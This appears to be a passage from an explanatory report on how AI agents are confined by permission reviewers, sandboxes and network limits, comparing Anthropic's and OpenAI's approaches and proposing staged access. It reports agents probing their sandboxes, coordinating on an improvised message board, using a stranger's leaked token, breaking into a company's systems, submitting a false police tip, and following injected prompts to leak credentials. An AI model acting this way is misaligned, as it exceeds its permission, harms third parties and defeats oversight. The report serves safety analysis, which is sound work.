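In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having them check its approvals would have added little. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

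In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. The models' own resistance explains nearly all of the auto mode result, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

Auto mode does much worse on harder cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8 per cent of the legitimate ones. The fixed rules never sent some of the missed actions to the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3 per cent of the actions it should have judged. Such tasks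 are rarer in ordinary work, but the result shows how much the 83 per cent figure depends on the choice of cases.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex's automatic reviewer only handles requests to go beyond the sandbox or another existing permission. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the party answering the request changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

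| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused them, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused them, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox had already made the other 9,280 unnecessary.

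OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. It denied 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2 per cent when the test also included deletion and tampering. OpenAI gives no separate false-alarm rate, but the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9 per cent may have been dangerous requests that the users should have refused. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies tested different cases.

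Unlike auto mode's classifier, the Codex reviewer reads tool output. This gives it more context but exposes it to injected text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The reviewer doesn't check actions that the sandbox already permits, so if a broad rule allows every Python command, those commands run without review. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to add narrow exceptions, such as one for a particular test command, instead of making the reviewer more lenient.

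### When the user submits the attacker's request

Both companies' reviewers judge an action partly by what the user asked for, and a deceived user can ask for something harmful. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, for example, an employee ran a prompt that a researcher had emailed, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. All the repeats used the same prompt, so they show how reliably Claude followed it, not how often employees would fall for such an email.

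Asking this employee for approval would have added almost no protection, because someone who has just requested the whole procedure will probably see a prompt about one of its steps as a sign that the procedure is working.

File and network limits stop the transfer no matter who requests it, but only if the deceived user can't lift them. If the blocked transfer produces a prompt, the user may approve it along with the rest. An administrator can rule out exceptions for credentials or send such requests to a second person who hasn't read the attacker's email. The second option applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of requiring two keys. Anthropic has since designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request. But the classifier has to recognise that secrets are being sent, and a user who trusts the email can leave auto mode or run the command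 herself.

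## What restriction costs and what connectivity risks

Limits on files and networks still hold when a user or a reviewing model approves the wrong thing, but they also block some legitimate work. How much they block depends on the task. The documentation agent needs one website, which the developer can name in advance. Suppose she also wants a research agent to check whether any library in her project has a known security flaw. The answer could be in a public database, on a mailing list or on a maintainer's blog, so she can't list the sites beforehand.

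### Three network settings

| Setting | Documentation agent | Research agent | Worst damage still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Writes the README from the code and a saved manual | Searches saved lists of flaws and misses recent ones | The agent ruins files it can write to, or puts a password or harmful instructions into a document that the developer publishes |
| Narrow allowlist | Also reads the current manual | Checks a few known databases, but can't follow a link to a blog | The agent also leaks data to an approved site, or misuses any function the site offers |
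| Open access with checks | Gains almost nothing | Follows a lead to any site | If the checks miss something, the agent also leaks data to anyone or harms other people's websites |

The documentation agent should clearly have a saved manual or a narrow allowlist. The choice is harder for the research agent, because each step towards open access makes it more useful and more dangerous. Open access also lets an agent harm strangers who get nothing from the task, whereas an agent without a network mostly harms the person who chose to use it.

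Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages allows open access with checks. It refuses addresses longer than 250 characters, addresses on blocked domains and addresses that haven't already appeared in the conversation. Willison (2025) thinks the last check, which stops Claude from making up addresses, gives the most protection, because data thieves commonly tell an agent to write private data into an address on their own site. But addresses in the user's messages and in some tool results count as having appeared, and both can contain a stranger's text. The checks also cover only page fetching, so an agent that can submit forms needs other checks.

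### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | No network | Narrow allowlist | Open access with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused | Any that need live data | Any that need an unlisted site | Few |
| Tasks done worse | Answers rely on old copies | Answers rely on too few sources | Hostile pages mislead the agent |
| Delay | Preparing copies and packages beforehand | New attempts after a refusal | Time for checks and reviews |
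| Upkeep | Refreshing the copies | Adding and removing sites | Maintaining monitors and searching records |
| Human attention | Little during the run | Requests for exceptions | Alerts and doubtful cases |

Lower-quality work is the hardest cost of restriction to notice. A refused task produces an error message, but an agent with an outdated list of flaws can still write a confident report that the project is safe. The developer would have to repeat the search herself to find out what the agent missed.

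Delay usually matters less, because most checks take far less time than the model's responses. Upkeep can take considerable work. *Avalon-M1*, for example, needed different network rules for different tasks.

Open access shifts much of the upkeep to after the run, when somebody has to find out what the agents did. Anthropic's first search for evaluation runs that had reached outside systems missed a set of records from runs with internet access, including an incident from January 2026. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records.

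Restriction can also reduce the need for supervision. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anyone approving each action. For the documentation agent, an hour of setting up an offline sandbox could prevent many interruptions.

### What experiments have held fixed

To measure these losses, researchers have to change the network setting while keeping the model and tasks the same. Researchers testing monitors have done this for rules on tool calls, and Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies and showed how much the choice of rules matters. But AgentDojo simulates its services, so those results don't show what an agent loses without the real web.

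The evidence on network access is less controlled. In *Avalon-M1*, sessions that downloaded the published fix scored far higher than the others, but all the sessions had the same access and the agents chose how to use it. The higher scores also came from copying the answer, which an experiment that counted only completed tasks would record as a benefit of connectivity.

The incidents at AI companies aren't controlled comparisons either. After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI reran its cybersecurity tasks, varying the agent's instructions and the software around the model but not the agent's network access.

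### Unsolved tasks at OpenAI

The tasks came from ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in a shared package service. OpenAI concludes that the difficult tasks contributed significantly to agents probing their sandbox and finding the board.

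The two percentages imply a large difference in rates. If the agents discussed *D* tasks in all, then

> (0.93 *D* / 198) ÷ (0.07 *D* / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

These cases don't show that denying network access caused the probing, because none of the agents was supposed to have open internet access and there is no connected group to compare them with. The tasks didn't need the internet. Agents tried to reach it to look for answers that might be online, and giving them access would have made cheating easier and the evaluation useless.

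Other explanations fit the figures. Agents took part in the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and an agent that can't solve its task will probably keep working longer than one that can. An agent that finishes quickly also has little reason to ask others for help. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, although ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be. Training contributed too, since OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents that completed a task by exploiting their surroundings, and this behaviour grew more common over one of the training runs.

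In a case from May 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but the task was impossible because the agent had no internet connection. OpenAI hadn't intended this. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to reach the internet through the package service.

A few days later, another agent, which had web access through OpenAI's cache, needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. When public searches failed, it used a stranger's access token that had been exposed online to keep looking. The earlier agent had no web access, but both overstepped after failing to get something they needed.

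OpenAI also observed that probing was particularly common when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working. This is OpenAI's most direct evidence that denied access can encourage probing, but it combines deliberate restrictions with ordinary faults. To separate them, researchers could give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks, run each with and without web access, and count attempts to get past the limits. If probing depended mainly on whether the task was solvable, removing broken tasks would reduce it more than loosening network restrictions would.

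### Evaluations with an open network

An agent whose task is blocked can do more harm if the network is open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an Anthropic research model that couldn't reach the fictional target of a security exercise. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. During part of the test, it recognised that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped, but it had already broken in.

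The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, as was its standard practice then. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 11 to 35 per cent. The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the tests ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard.

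Anthropic then found problems outside security exercises. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its earlier security incidents.

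In response, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. The restriction covers all of them until the company is confident that it can control its agents. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training, which teaches models to act as people intend, isn't yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. The sensitive form that Claude submitted was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder.

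Offline evaluations can't measure some of the behaviour that led to this decision. Researchers can save web pages to test how well a model reads and summarises them, and build a fake police website to test whether it submits a false tip. But a fake site contains only the flaws and temptations its builders thought of. Researchers also can't use offline tests to measure how well an agent finds a page published that morning, or see what it does when a real site changes, requires payment or blocks it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the copy as a test. If Anthropic's products keep web access while its evaluations don't, customers may be the first to encounter some failures.

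Stronger checks might eventually allow live access again. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It would be less likely to catch a false tip submitted through a public form, because that doesn't look like an escape.

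### Limiting the damage and deploying

Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, not using them also becomes a disadvantage. It thinks the balance now strongly favours adoption, provided developers can make the products safe. The engineering problem is then to limit the damage one failure can do. An agent that can only read a database, for example, suits many more uses than one that can change it.

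A simple calculation shows why the limit matters so much. If a task is worth *b*, fails badly with probability *p* and then does damage *D*, its expected value is

> b − pD

In a hypothetical example, a task is worth $15 with a narrow allowlist and $20 with open access, and one task in 10,000 is assumed to fail badly in both settings. If a failure does $10,000 of damage with the allowlist and $1 million with open access, the expected values per task are $14 and −$80. Open access is better only if the shared failure rate is below about one in 200,000.

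The calculation is hard to apply because nobody knows *D* for an agent on the open web. Anthropic misjudged it even for a narrow allowlist, because the address of its own service, which was on the list, allowed uploads to other customers' accounts. The calculation also adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though the user gets the extra $5 of value and the police department that receives a false tip gets only the damage.

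Anthropic doesn't always favour deployment. It held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it thought the possible damage was too great, and its October decision fits the same reasoning. Anthropic's argument is strongest for tasks like the documentation agent's, where the developer can list everything the agent can reach.

### Harm that spreads between sandboxes

Limiting each agent separately may not limit what many agents do together. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's agents used their shared package service to divide up work. He also cites OpenAI's evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, which are texts that get an agent to copy them to places where other agents will read them. Green describes his post as mostly refereeing other people's arguments,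 and he notes that nobody has yet seen such an injection outside research.

Separate sandboxes don't stop such a text if the agents can exchange messages. Suppose that *c* other agents read whatever an affected agent writes, and each follows the text with probability *p*. Each affected agent then affects *cp* others on average, and the text spreads when

> cp > 1

If agents follow a self-spreading malicious instruction once in every 1,000 times they read it, each agent that follows it must pass it to more than 1,000 readers for it to keep spreading. If they follow it once in 20 times, it needs just over 20 readers per agent, and a busy company chat channel could easily have that many. Real networks are less uniform than this calculation assumes, but connecting more agents can still cancel out an improvement in each model's resistance.

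A defender of sandboxing can reply that, by Lampson's rule, a sandbox with a writable shared service was never properly closed. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. Removing such a service is a good solution for evaluations, where agents rarely need to communicate.

Isolation works less well in an office, where agents are useful partly because they share mail, documents and code. An organisation therefore has to control the shared channels, for example by labelling text from outside and preventing agents from treating it as instructions. Even isolated research systems are hard to close off. Green reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

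### Authorisation and alignment

Wei and Xiong argue that authorisation should be the main control on agents, ahead of the model's alignment. They cite research suggesting that agents may always be vulnerable to prompt injection, and conclude that protection has to come from the system around the model.

OpenAI's rerun of ExploitGym is evidence that the model's behaviour also matters a great deal. In preliminary tests, agents compromised systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI replaced the shorter, more general instructions it had used for these evaluations with the instructions and surrounding software from its Codex product. An agent that rarely tries to break out is less likely to exploit any undiscovered flaws in the sandbox.

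But even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attempts that authorisation has to deal with. If an agent overstepped in one run out of ten before the change and one in 1,000 afterwards, 10,000 runs would still include about ten cases.

The open web makes this difficult, because most websites don't supply the effect contracts that Wei and Xiong's system needs. If a grant forbade the research agent from submitting forms, the software enforcing it would have to recognise a submission on any site, including sites where opening a link changes something. Authorisation is therefore more dependable for the documentation agent than for the research agent, which has to rely more on the model's behaviour.

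### Staged access

The research agent doesn't need all its access at once. It could start with limited exploration, as Zhou and Zhang suggest, because choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. Any extra access would then be a separate decision. For the research agent, this could work as follows:

1. An offline agent reads the private code and produces a list of library names.
2. The research agent receives only that list and searches a cached index of the web. It can't log in, submit forms or open live pages.
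3. It returns a plan that names the sites it wants to read, the reason for each and the data it would have to send.
4. Software compares the plan with the grant. If the plan needs more, the agent looks for a less intrusive alternative before asking the developer.
5. A new sandbox opens only the chosen sites and closes when the task ends.

Only the research agent has a network connection, and it never sees the code that the other agent reads. If hijacked, it could still reveal the project's list of libraries, which would help an attacker look for weaknesses, but it couldn't leak the developer's passwords.

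Zhou and Zhang also propose grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The developer could then approve "read these four sites for this report" once instead of approving every page. They want the request to show what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive plan exists.

Staged access is a proposed research direction, and its proposers haven't tested it. A hostile page in the search index could recommend an attacker's site, which would then appear in the agent's plan with a plausible reason. Starting the last stage with a fresh conversation would keep the page's text away from the agent that has live access, but the developer would still have to notice the suspicious site. The stages also add delay, especially if the first plan fails and the agent has to explore again.

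If the first stage is too restrictive, the agent may find no workable plan, which would leave it in much the same position as the OpenAI agent that couldn't reach the spreadsheet files. It therefore needs an acceptable way to stop. The developer could tell it to return an incomplete report that lists the libraries it couldn't check and the sites it couldn't open.
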